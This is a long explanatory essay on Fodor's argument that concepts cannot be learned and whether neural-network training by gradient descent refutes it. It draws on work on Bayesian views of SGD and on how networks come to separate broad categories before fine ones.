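# Does training a neural network by gradient descent count as learning new concepts?

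## The argument against learning concepts, and how a network is trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Before training, the strengths of the connections are usually random numbers, and the output is noise. After training, the same program may transcribe speech or continue a sentence. Suppose engineers train a small network to predict the next letter of English text. At the start, none of its units responds specifically to vowels. By the end, one unit may be active for a, e, i, o and u and inactive for the other letters, although nothing in the text marked the vowels as a group. It is natural to say that the network has learned a category it did not have before.

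Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind, argued that nothing, including a person, can learn a concept. By a concept he meant a mental representation that expresses a property and combines with others to make thoughts. For example, the concept DOG (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) expresses the property of being a dog and is part of the thought that dogs bark. Fodor reasoned that learning a concept means testing a guess about what it applies to. The guess already has to contain the concept, so anyone who could learn the concept already has it. Most of his readers found this conclusion absurd, but they have never agreed on where the mistake is.

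*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) identifies versions of Fodor's argument from 1975, 1981 and 2008 that differ in both their premises and their conclusions. A fact about how networks are trained may therefore refute one version but not another.

### 1975: learning cannot add expressive power

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) mainly defends the idea that thinking takes place in an internal, language-like code, and discusses how anyone could learn such a code along the way. Psychologists already had a standard experiment on concept learning, which *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis 2002) describes using the made-up word "flurg". A subject looks at cards with coloured shapes on them and judges whether each one is flurg. The experimenter, who has privately decided that "flurg" means green, tells her whether she is right. She may first guess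 that flurg things are circles. When a red circle turns out not to be flurg, she drops that guess and tries another, and eventually she settles on green.

Fodor agreed that the subject finds something out, but he denied that she acquires the concept GREEN. She needed GREEN both to frame the correct hypothesis and to register the evidence for it, so she had it before she saw the first card. She ends up with a new belief, that flurg things are the green ones. Fodor called this belief fixation, and he thought that everything psychologists called concept learning was really belief fixation.

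He concluded that learning cannot increase expressive power, the range of things that a system of representations can represent. He assumed that learning consists of forming and confirming hypotheses, which a learner can frame only in concepts she already has. If the target concept is a combination of those, she could already express it. If it is primitive, meaning that it is not built out of other concepts, then no combination of her present concepts states its content. The only hypothesis that would state it contains the concept she lacks, so she cannot frame it.

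Rule and Piantadosi give the example of a child who starts with the concepts CAUSE, GO and UP. The child can combine these into a concept of lifting, in which one thing causes another to go up. A few starting concepts and a few ways of combining them produce an enormous number of possible concepts, and the child may not have considered most of them. But the starting concepts were always enough to express them all. Similarly, no program written in Python enables the language to express something it couldn't express before.

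Fodor presented the argument to a wider audience in 1975, at a debate at Royaumont in France between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget held that children pass through stages, each with a stronger conceptual system than the last. Fodor was willing to accept the stages. As *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014) reconstructs his objection, children can't get from a weaker system to a stronger one by induction, because the stronger concepts must already be among the hypotheses that induction selects from. On Fodor's account, maturation might add concepts, as it adds teeth, but experience only determines which of the available concepts an organism ends up using.

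*Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* treats all this as practically a tautology, because a learner has to choose from some range of options, and the range has to come from somewhere. On that reading, the claim is very safe but rather weak. If every learner has a given range of options, then empiricists are nativists too, and the remaining dispute is about how rich the range is and what shape it has. Rule and Piantadosi object differently. They think it unlikely that humans have any expressive power left to gain in principle, so learning's failure to add any is no objection to it. But a good new combination makes a real difference to what people can do in practice, with limited memory and time.

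### 1981: most word-sized concepts are primitive

The 1975 argument leaves room for a modest view on which people are born with a small stock of primitives and build everything else. Fodor closed off most of that room in an essay of 1981. In outline, following Laurence and Margolis, the argument goes:

1. Leaving aside miracles and science fiction, a concept is either learned or innate.
2. Learning a concept takes hypothesis testing.
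3. Hypothesis testing can yield only structured concepts, those that have other concepts as parts.
4. Word-sized concepts, with few exceptions, have no such parts.
5. So word-sized concepts, with few exceptions, are innate.

The third premise leaves room for learning structured concepts. Such a concept can be assembled during the testing, and the learner can describe her evidence using only its parts. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor suggested that the combination might at first be available only as a hypothesis, not for use in memory or reasoning, and become available to the rest of the mind once the evidence had confirmed it. On this account, people can learn BACHELOR from UNMARRIED and MAN. But as *50,000 Innate Concepts* notes, Fodor came to think this hopeless as a general solution, because so few English words have definitions.

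Fodor's main example was the verb "paint", which he claimed nobody could define even using the noun "paint". If painting something means covering it with paint, then an exploding paint factory paints the bystanders. If an agent must do the covering, then somebody who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes has painted them. If the agent must also do it intentionally, then Michelangelo was painting the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, when he was in fact painting a picture on it. If covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, then Michelangelo painted the tip of his brush each time he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis observe that Fodor may be unfair here, since a sentence can be odd to say without being false.

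Many psychologists had given up on definitions in favour of prototypes, which are lists of the features that things of a kind tend to have. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine the way concepts must. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but you can't work out from these that the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

If both kinds of structure fail, the innate stock of concepts has to be huge. An educated adult knows at least 60,000 words, and the concepts behind them include MODEM and CARBURETOR. This view is radical concept nativism, and it made Fodor notorious, although he admitted at the end of the essay that he was not convinced himself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. Laurence and Margolis grant this response some merit but call it very weak, because it doesn't locate the mistake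 in Fodor's argument.

Laurence and Margolis also observe that the 1981 argument does not need hypothesis testing. It can say instead that every concept is either innate or constructed from primitives, that constructed concepts have structure, and that word-sized concepts do not, so word-sized concepts must be innate. Pointing out that training a network involves no hypotheses therefore does not answer the argument. An answer would have to show how a concept with no conceptual parts can arise without being innate. Laurence and Margolis accordingly deny that connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks, has any special advantage against Fodor. Some connectionist theories build concepts out of "microfeatures", and these face the same objections as definitions do. Others are compatible with the answer Laurence and Margolis favour, that people do learn primitive concepts.

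### 2008: not even complex concepts

Fodor later decided that he had conceded too much. He told a 2005 symposium that the long quarrel over definitions had been beside the point (transcript in Cognitive Science Society, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, 2005). In his view, nobody can learn BACHELOR even if "unmarried man" defines it perfectly. *LOT 2* (2008) states the argument in full, using GREEN OR TRIANGULAR as its example.

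A learner who acquires the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses must at some point consider whether the things in question are the ones that are green or triangular. To do this, she must think of things as green or triangular. But anyone who can do that already has the concept, since that is all it takes to have it. She therefore had the concept before the evidence came in, so she cannot have acquired it by confirming the hypothesis. The argument applies to both simple and complex concepts, and it doesn't depend on any finding about English verbs. Fodor now thought one could know a priori, without looking at the evidence, that concept learning is impossible.

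The argument depends on the premise that thinking of a property is enough for having its concept. Fodor set this premise against what he called pragmatism, the view that to have a concept is to have a skill, usually the skill of sorting things that fall under it from things that do not. In the transcript from the Cognitive Science Society, he insists that pragmatists have the order of dependence backwards, because people sort things by thinking about which are which, and they can think about plenty of things they cannot sort. If Fodor is right about concepts, the vowel detector's success at sorting vowels from other things does not by itself show that the network has the concept VOWEL.

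Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, defend hypothesis testing against the charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who has missed a class and tries to work out the steps of a Scottish country dance by watching the others. She represents the sequence to herself, sees that she has it wrong, watches again and corrects it, until one omission is left. She puts together the complete description only after watching once more and realising that the missing move comes just before the final turn. She had all the evidence before she had the finished concept, so she did not need the concept to weigh the evidence. In a less tidy case, she would assemble the full description first and check it afterwards. For such cases, Margolis and Laurence suggest that learning takes place over time and can include both getting the concept and confirming that it is the right one. Deigan (2021),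 in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, also defends hypothesis testing against the charge of circularity.

The dancer seems a good counterexample to Fodor's sweeping 2008 claim, but not to his older claim that primitive concepts can't be learned. Each of her corrections rearranged moves she could already represent, and a primitive concept has no parts to rearrange. Rule and Piantadosi find that the case against learning primitives is one of the few things that stay the same in every version of Fodor's argument, and most of his critics have targeted it.

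### Learned, acquired, triggered, innate

Acquisition is any process by which a mind comes to have a concept, and learning is one such process. For Fodor, learning differs from other kinds of acquisition because it involves a rational connection between the experience and the concept. If people learn COW from cows, their encounters with cows must give them evidence about what COW applies to. He contrasted this with getting a concept from an operation, a pill or a bang on the head. These processes are brute-causal, meaning that the cause produces the concept without giving the mind a reason for it. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of somebody who acquires SATURN on first seeing a swan.

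Triggering is the brute-causal process that Fodor relied on in 1981. An experience switches on a concept that the organism's biology had already made available. Fodor counted these concepts as innate, even if they are missing at birth, because biology fixes both which concepts are possible and which stimuli trigger them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees that people do not generally get their concepts by confirming definitions, but he denies that the alternative is triggering. He argues that the experiences that lead to a concept are not arbitrary, and that the mind processes them to form the concept.

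In 1981 Fodor inferred that any unlearned concept must be innate. He later rejected that inference. He told the 2005 symposium that there are possibilities besides learned and innate, and he pointed to imprinting in animals and the setting of parameters in language. In 2008 he sketched a process in which brain tissue turns a learned stereotype into a concept by a step that is not learning. Laurence and Margolis report that Jerry Samet had made a similar point against the early argument. He compared concepts to colds, which people catch without learning them or being born with them, and to a camera's pictures, which are neither taught to it nor built into it.

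So if training gives a network a concept it lacked, that counts against Fodor's 1981 position but not his 2008 one. On the later view, he can agree that the network acquired the concept and still ask why anyone should call the process learning.

### What happens in training

Networks were already discussed at Royaumont. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, the published version of his contribution there, Papert (1980) described the perceptron, a machine that decides whether a picture has some property, such as being a square. Many small detectors each apply a fixed yes-or-no test to one tiny region of the picture. A central part counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, multiplies each result by a weight, which is a number that determines how much that result matters, and adds up the products. If the total passes a threshold, the machine classifies the picture as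 a square. When the classification is wrong, feedback leads to a change in the weights.

Papert used the perceptron to show how unclear the word "innate" is. An adapted theorem of Euler's shows that a perceptron can learn to tell whether a picture contains fewer than some number of black blobs, at least if the blobs have no holes. Yet each of its detectors receives input from only a tiny part of the picture, and nothing in the wiring diagram looks like counting. Papert concluded that even someone who knew the wiring and the mathematics completely could not say whether number was innate in the machine; it was innate in some senses of the word but not in others.

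Today's networks have the same basic parts, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals from units in the layer before it by the weights on those connections, adds up the results and passes on an activity level that depends on the sum. The first layer receives the input, here the letters of the text so far, and the last gives the output, here a probability for each letter that might come next. The layers between them are called hidden because neither the input nor the desired output specifies what their units should do. In Papert's machine, training changed only how much each local detector counted, but in a network with hidden layers it also changes the detectors themselves.

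Engineers choose the number of units and the pattern of connections, and then normally set the initial weights at random. Random weights allow the units in a hidden layer to come to do different jobs, because units that began with identical weights would all change in the same way.

Training starts with a stretch of text and the network's prediction of the next letter. If the next letter is "u", the error is larger the lower the probability the network gave to "u". For every weight in the network, the training program then calculates how the error would change if that weight alone were slightly larger. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and moves it further where the effect is stronger. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on new stretches of text, often millions of times. In English, different letters tend to follow vowels and consonants,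 so a hidden unit that responds differently to the two can help reduce the error. Many small adjustments may gradually produce such a unit, even though the program never contains an instruction about vowels.

It is disputable whether anything in this process counts as a hypothesis. The editorial introduction to Papert's chapter describes the perceptron as forming and testing hypotheses, but Papert's own description of the learning mechanism mentions only feedback and altered weights.

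The vowel detector could be interpreted in several ways. Training may refute Fodor's argument outright. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) takes roughly this position, using a simple neural example to illustrate how stronger structures might emerge by self-organization instead of by combination. Training may fall outside the argument only because it isn't learning, if adjusting weights is more like the pill and the bang on the head than like weighing evidence. It may merely select among options fixed in advance, since, as Rule and Piantadosi point out in setting out Fodor's case, changing the weights doesn't change the range of possible settings. Or it may be a kind of learning that the argument overlooked, which would fit the claim in *Origins of Concepts* (2020) that a mind can learn new primitive concepts through several mechanisms.

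## Whether a weight update tests a hypothesis

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs its input x multiplied by w. Suppose w is 0.2 and the first training example pairs the input 1.5 with the target 1. The output is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is 0.7 too low. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which here is 0.245.

The training program then calculates the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes. For this network the gradient is the output minus the target, multiplied by the input: (0.3 − 1) × 1.5 = −1.05. The minus sign means a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size an engineer has chosen, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. The new weight is 0.2 + 0.105 = 0.305. The output is now 0.4575 and the error is about 0.147. Ten such steps on the same example bring the output to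 about 0.945. The formula for the gradient is longer in a larger network, but the program changes each weight in the same way.

Fodor's arguments of 1975 and 2008 are about learners who test hypotheses, so they apply to training only if something in training is a hypothesis. The obvious candidate is the weight. Setting w to 0.2 amounts to claiming that the right output is 0.2 times the input, and machine learning researchers do use "hypothesis" for any function a network might compute. The example is then evidence against that claim, but it is hard to find anything that gets confirmed. The example also counts against the new weight, 0.305, which gives an output of 0.4575 when the right answer was 1, and the program adopts 0.305 without first checking it against anything.

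It is also hard to find a rival hypothesis in gradient descent, because the computer holds only one value of w at a time. The gradient implies that slightly larger values would do better, but the program gets it from a formula and never tries those values. A different program might calculate the error for weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, get 0.361, 0.245 and 0.151, and keep 0.3. That program would compare candidates and pick the one that best fits the evidence. It would end up with almost the same weight as gradient descent, so you can't tell from the change in the weight whether a program compared alternatives.

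### Alternatives and evidence

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014) says that a mechanism that tests hypotheses must entertain alternatives and choose among them on the basis of evidence. A gradient step entertains no alternatives, but it does depend on evidence. If the target had been 0 instead of 1, the gradient would have been 0.45 and the weight would have fallen to 0.155. The effect of Fodor's pill does not depend on evidence, since a pill that produced the concept COW would produce it whatever cows were like.

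Carey's own example of learning without considering alternatives is the indigo bunting, a songbird that migrates at night and steers by the stars. The part of the sky that marks north shifts over thousands of years, so natural selection is unlikely to have given the birds an innate representation of it. Instead, nestlings watch the sky turn and store the pattern of stars around its centre of rotation. Stephen Emlen showed this in a planetarium by making the sky rotate around an arbitrary point, which the birds later took for north. A bunting could store any of a vast number of patterns, but it never considers more than the one it stores. Carey concludes that the bird learns where north is without testing any hypotheses.

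She therefore defines learning more broadly. A change in a representation counts as learning if it responds to input that a scientist can recognise as evidence bearing on the change. The learner may also evaluate the evidence, as in hypothesis testing, but need not. A gradient step seems to meet this standard if the weights help to represent something. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, who trained a well-known network on facts about plants and animals, likewise deny that their network tests hypotheses. Fodor would reply that only hypothesis testing counts as learning. The comparison with the bunting is also imperfect, because the bird has an evolved use for a star pattern before it acquires one, while a network has no use ready for a vowel detector.

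Testing hypotheses may not require considering several alternatives at once. The subject in the "flurg" experiment may have only one guess in mind at a time, just as training has only one weight setting at a time. But she checks each guess against the next card and rejects it if it fails. Ordinary gradient descent has no such check. If an update makes the error larger, the program keeps the new weights and calculates the next step from there. Engineers often train several networks and keep the one that performs best on fresh data, but then it is the engineers who are testing hypotheses, by using evidence to choose among rivals.

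### Training as Bayesian updating

A defender of the hypothesis-testing view can answer that training as a whole may test hypotheses, even though no single weight update does. When a person tests a hypothesis, nobody would expect to find it in one firing of one neuron.

The best-developed version of this idea uses Bayesian inference, a mathematical account of how evidence should change degrees of belief. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before she sees the evidence. She multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. She then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives her the posterior, her new probability for each hypothesis.

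Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, apply this to networks by treating functions as the hypotheses. ("SGD" is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.) They define the prior of a function as the probability that a network with random weights computes it:

P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute f.

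The likelihood is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. The posterior therefore keeps only the functions that fit the data and preserves their relative probabilities. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 random settings of the weights compute function A, 2 in every 1,000 compute function B, and no other function fits the training data. Then A has a posterior probability of 80 per cent and B has 20 per cent.

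Researchers can draw from this posterior directly with a method called Guess and Check. They draw random weights, test the network on the training data, and discard it and draw again if it makes a mistake. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) explains that the first network to pass amounts to a single draw from the posterior. Guess and Check has both of Carey's marks, since it goes through alternatives and uses the evidence to choose between them. If gradient descent gave the same results, that would be some reason to regard it as a faster way of doing the same thing.

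Mingard and colleagues tested whether it does. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained a million of these networks from different random starting weights, stopped each after its first error-free pass through the training images, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. Each of the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers counted as a different function. They then drew a million samples from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior and compared how often each function appeared among the trained networks and among the samples.

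The two distributions were very similar. Gradient descent found 913 of the functions in the Bayesian sample, and these made up 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability and 97.70 per cent of the probability under gradient descent. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under either method, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples and 1.88 per cent for the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, other variants of gradient descent, and other data, including film reviews and pictures of clothing. They concluded that the preference for functions that work on new data comes mainly from the prior and secondarily from gradient descent.

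The agreement was much weaker when the researchers gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels. Trained networks then misclassified 13.4 per cent of new images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the Bayesian samples. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under gradient descent. So gradient descent was finding many functions that Bayesian sampling would almost never produce. The experiments were also small, with two categories and at most 100 or so test items in every task. And the researchers used an approximation to the posterior that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because drawing weights at random would have taken far too long.

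In a later study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior. Their networks learned rules that give a yes or no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. Those inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are about 3 × 10^38 possible rules. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and found that simple rules, those with short descriptions, were far more probable than complicated ones. This preference weakened when they drew the weights from a wider range.

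They then trained networks on half the inputs and tested them on the other half. Networks whose initial weights came from the wider range did much worse when the correct rule was simple. To predict how complex the trained networks' rules would be, the researchers also multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of the likelihood. The predictions were close to the results of 1,000 training runs, for several target rules and amounts of data.

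This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the prior and the results of training changed as predicted. It isn't decisive, since a wider range of initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts and may affect how it proceeds. The prediction is also about how complex the learned rules are, not which rule a network learns. Mingard and colleagues allow that gradient descent adds biases beyond the prior. They think it probably enables networks to learn features, and that such additions probably account for much of the progress in large language models.

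### How good the match is

Later work supports a looser connection between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) judge that training a real network probably does not simply sample from the posterior. They argue that within a single region of good weight settings, gradient descent does not visit the settings in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a given region is roughly proportional to the region's size. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) conclude that late in training, the weights settle into something like a modified posterior, which also reflects how easily gradient descent can get from one weight setting to another.

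More direct comparisons of gradient descent with random sampling gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein used Guess and Check with at most 32 training examples and found that the resulting networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics with much more data, and found that typical networks with low training error often did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Across three architectures and two image datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had similarly found closer agreement between the two methods with 20,000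 training images than with 1,000.

The Bayesian description seems to be a fair approximation for small networks with plenty of clean data, and a worse one when data are scarce or noisy. But it does not describe the training procedure. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of weights has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region around those of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, where behaviour is nearly identical, so guessing and checking could never have found this model. The estimate doesn't refute the Bayesian claim, because that claim is only about relative probabilities and other weights might make an equally good model.

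### Behaving as if one had weighed hypotheses

The difference in procedure may not matter if the results are about the same. Suppose the one-weight network also has a second weight, which multiplies a second input, and that this input is 0 in the only training example. If both weights start at random values, training always brings the first to two thirds, which gives the target of 1, and never moves the second, because it has no effect on the error. Over a thousand runs, the first weight has the same final value every time, and the second is as spread out as it was at the start. This is exactly the result of Bayesian updating, which gives certainty about the first weight and leaves opinion about the second unchanged.

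Yet in each run the second weight keeps its initial value, and nothing in the model represents a belief about it. The spread that matches the posterior exists only across the thousand runs. Likewise, the prior in the experiments on digits describes what random weights tend to compute. Each network in those experiments computed one function at a time and contained no list of functions with their probabilities.

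A system can also resemble a Bayesian fairly easily. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes, in discussing the 2025 experiments, that any predictor favors simplicity under some measure of description length. Mingard and colleagues compare their results to the evolution of RNA molecules, which also reaches roughly the structures that random sampling of genetic sequences would most often produce. Nobody takes this to mean that RNA evaluates hypotheses about structures. A more modest explanation for both cases is that when some outcomes take up vastly more of a space than others, many kinds of search will find them first. This also explains why the match got worse with random labels, which reduce the differences in size.

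Using the Bayesian results to support Fodor raises a further problem. His charge of circularity depends on the learner actually considering the hypothesis, which requires already having the concept. If a network can test hypotheses merely by behaving as if it had considered them, it need not consider any, and the circularity does not arise. If testing hypotheses does require considering them, the experiments give no reason to think that networks test hypotheses. Either way, the Bayesian results do not show that a network must have a concept before training can give it one.

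The Bayesian description also reveals little about new features, because it distinguishes networks by their answers. Two networks can give the same answers even if only one has a vowel detector in its hidden layer. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews a case in which gradient descent is provably equivalent, under certain assumptions, to drawing from the posterior. In that case training changes only the last layer and the hidden units keep their initial random weights, so the equivalence holds in a network that forms no new detectors.

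### Deigan's lucky thoughts

Deigan grants, for the sake of argument, that learning a concept takes hypothesis testing and that the learner must consider a hypothesis containing the concept, though he is sympathetic to the view that people can also learn concepts in other ways. He argues that Fodor's circle can still be broken. In Deigan's reconstruction, Fodor states one assumption about ability, that anyone able to think of things as magnetic has the concept MAGNETIC, and needs a second, unstated one, that anyone who does something was able to do it. Without the second assumption, a learner might think of things as magnetic before she is able to, and so before she has the concept.

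Deigan argues that this assumption is false when luck plays a large enough part, a point he takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one with the help of a tree and a gust of wind, but he doesn't have the ability to hit holes-in-one. Someone may pull ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls, but she doesn't have the ability to pull out that ball in particular.

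Many cognitive scientists think that people test hypotheses by a partly random procedure, and Deigan uses a model of this kind by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum. In his example, a child starts with the theory that some objects are magnets, which attract one another, and all the rest are inert. The procedure replaces a random part of the theory with newly generated material. If the new theory makes the child's observations more probable, she adopts it. If not, she may still adopt it, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. One random change introduces a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which do not attract one another. This theory fits better, so she keeps it and starts using it. She first thinks of things as magnetic by chance, but she acquires a stable ability to do so because the evidence favours the theory.

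One worry is that the hypotheses must already be in the child's mind. Ullman and his co-authors partly concede this to Fodor, but Deigan thinks they shouldn't. The procedure builds each theory when it needs one, and someone can be able to produce English sentences without already representing every sentence she might produce.

Evaluating the new theory is harder for Deigan to explain, because working out how well a theory fits the observations looks like a systematic use of it, not luck. He answers with another golfer, whose wild shot lands a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the easy putt from there, but he still lacks the ability to play the hole that well. Similarly, the child can evaluate a theory she thought of by chance, without being able to think of it again. This answer is coherent, but it depends on how human memory works. Deigan admits that some learners might be able to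 think a thought again as soon as they have had it once. They would get the concept from the fluke, before the evidence had any effect. Margolis and Laurence say that if their dancer had hit on the right sequence by a wild guess before seeing the dance, there would be little reason to say she had learned it.

Training a network also involves chance, in the initial weights and in the choice of examples for each batch, but neither plays the part that chance plays in Deigan's argument. The program starts with random weights and changes them, usually until the network computes something quite different. It doesn't evaluate the initial draw and then keep or reject it. Guess and Check would fit Deigan's argument much better, since its finished network is a lucky draw that has passed a test. Random batches determine which evidence the program uses next, much as shuffling the cards would in the "flurg"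 experiment, but the update itself is fully determined by the current weights and the batch.

Batches add some randomness to the path the weights take. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, with a constant step size, the weights move towards a good setting and then bounce around near it, and shows that a suitable step size makes the bouncing approximate a posterior. Each bounce could be seen as a random proposal, but gradient descent has no step like the one in the magnet model, where the child compares each proposal with her current theory before deciding whether to adopt it. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) reports that a standard method of sampling from the posterior becomes plain gradient descent, apart from the source of the noise, if one leaves out the Metropolis–Hastings correction, the step that accepts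 or rejects each proposal.

The outcome of training isn't much of a fluke either. In the experiment on digits, a million random starts led mostly to the same few tens of functions out of 10^30. A golfer who hit holes-in-one that reliably would have the ability to hit them. Deigan's argument is a serious answer to Fodor's 2008 claim about people, if people come up with hypotheses at random. But the argument isn't needed for a network trained in the ordinary way. Gradient descent can build a vowel detector through thousands of small changes to the weights, and the network doesn't have to represent anything as a vowel before the detector exists.

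## How training builds a category in a small network

Rogers and McClelland presented their network of plants and animals at the 2005 symposium on Fodor's puzzle, and it is simple enough to show a category forming. Eight of its input units stand for items: a canary, a robin, two fish, a pine, an oak, a rose and a daisy. Four more stand for contexts, such as "can" and "has". The output units stand for properties, such as moving, flying, singing and having feathers. When "canary" and "can" are switched on, the correct outputs are grow, move, fly and sing, while for "pine" and "can" the only correct output is grow. Rogers and McClelland took these facts from Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's well-known model of human memory, which arranges them in a tree.

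Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes the canary more like the robin than like the oak. The item units feed the first hidden layer, which receives nothing from the context units. The pattern of activity in this layer is the network's representation of the item. A later layer combines it with the context and passes the result to the output units. If the canary and the robin end up with similar patterns in the first hidden layer, training has made them similar.

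Rogers and McClelland started with small random weights, so the network made nearly the same useless prediction about everything. They then trained it on the facts and tracked the distances between its eight representations, which began close together. The four animals separated from the four plants first, while the canary was still no closer to the robin than to the fish. Later the birds split from the fish and the flowers from the trees, rather abruptly, and the individual items separated last. Jean Mandler, a developmental psychologist, had told the same symposium that infants' concepts also develop from broad to specific, with ANIMAL before DOG and CONTAINER before CUP.

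In the transcript from the Cognitive Science Society, Rogers explains the order by how learning about one item affects the others. While all the items have nearly the same representation, anything the network learns about one carries over to the rest. This does no harm when the network learns about growing, because all the items grow. But an update that makes the network predict that canaries move also makes it predict that pines move, and the next example about pines undoes it. Once the animals differ slightly from the plants, what the network learns about the canary carries over more to the fish than to the pine. The later weights can then use the difference to predict movement. Bringing the animals' representations closer together now improves the predictions, so further updates do that. Flying has little effect at this stage, because the hidden layer does not yet separate things that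 fly from things that swim.

This bears on why a learner attends to one property and not another, a question the psychologist Rochel Gelman kept asking the panel. Fodor answered that it depends on which concepts the learner was born with. In the network, all the property units start out equal, and movement matters before flight only because it occurs together with more of the other properties. Frank Keil, another psychologist on the panel, said he had thought this kind of top-down influence was a hallmark of abstract causal knowledge. But Fodor's answer still has some force, because Rogers and McClelland supplied the property units.

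### Why the broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order exactly for a simpler network. It has one hidden layer and no context units, and it is linear, meaning that each unit outputs only the weighted sum of its inputs.

Their calculation uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its strength, s, measures how much of the data the pairing accounts for. A slightly enlarged version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The mode for what all four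 share has a relative strength of about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. The animal–plant contrast is the strongest of the three because it involves all four items and the properties that members of each kingdom share.

In the linear network the modes do not change during training. What changes is how much of each mode the network has picked up. If this amount is a, and starts at a small value a₀, then

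a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Here t is the number of passes through the training data, and τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. The amount begins at a₀ and ends at s.

The curve has this shape because the network has two layers of weights. The smallest case is a chain of two weights, u and v, in which the output is the input times u times v. The gradient for u contains v as a factor, and the gradient for v contains u. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are too, so the weights barely change at first. As each weight grows, it speeds up the growth of the other. If the two are equal, their product a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, and the formula above solves that equation. Growth slows again as a approaches s.

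Suppose one mode has a strength of 4 and another a strength of 1, with a₀ = 0.01 and τ = 1. The strong mode reaches half its final value at t = 0.75, when the weak mode is at only 4 per cent of its final value. At t = 1.25, the strong mode is at 98 per cent and the weak mode at 11 per cent. The weak mode reaches half its final value at t = 2.3. For a good part of training, the network has learned the broad distinction but almost none of the fine one.

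A network without a hidden layer has no such period. It has one weight where the chain had two, so the weaker mode is not delayed at the start. With the same numbers, both modes reach half strength at about t = 0.69.

The four-item example also shows what the network predicts along the way. Suppose that each mode is either fully learned or not learned at all. The predictions for "can fly", where 1 means yes and 0 means no, are then:

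| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also canary–salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the network predicts the average for animals for both the canary and the salmon. Its prediction for the salmon also gets worse before it gets better. Saxe and colleagues report the same pattern in their own simulation, where the network's prediction that salmon can fly rises and then falls. They compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned by observing worms. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of error.

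The network extends new facts to other items in the same way. Suppose an engineer teaches it a new property of the canary at the middle stage, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. By their formula, the network will then predict the property at full strength for the salmon and at about 0.21 for the oak. If the engineer waits until the end of training, the predictions are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Children's guesses about which other things share a new property similarly narrow as they get older.

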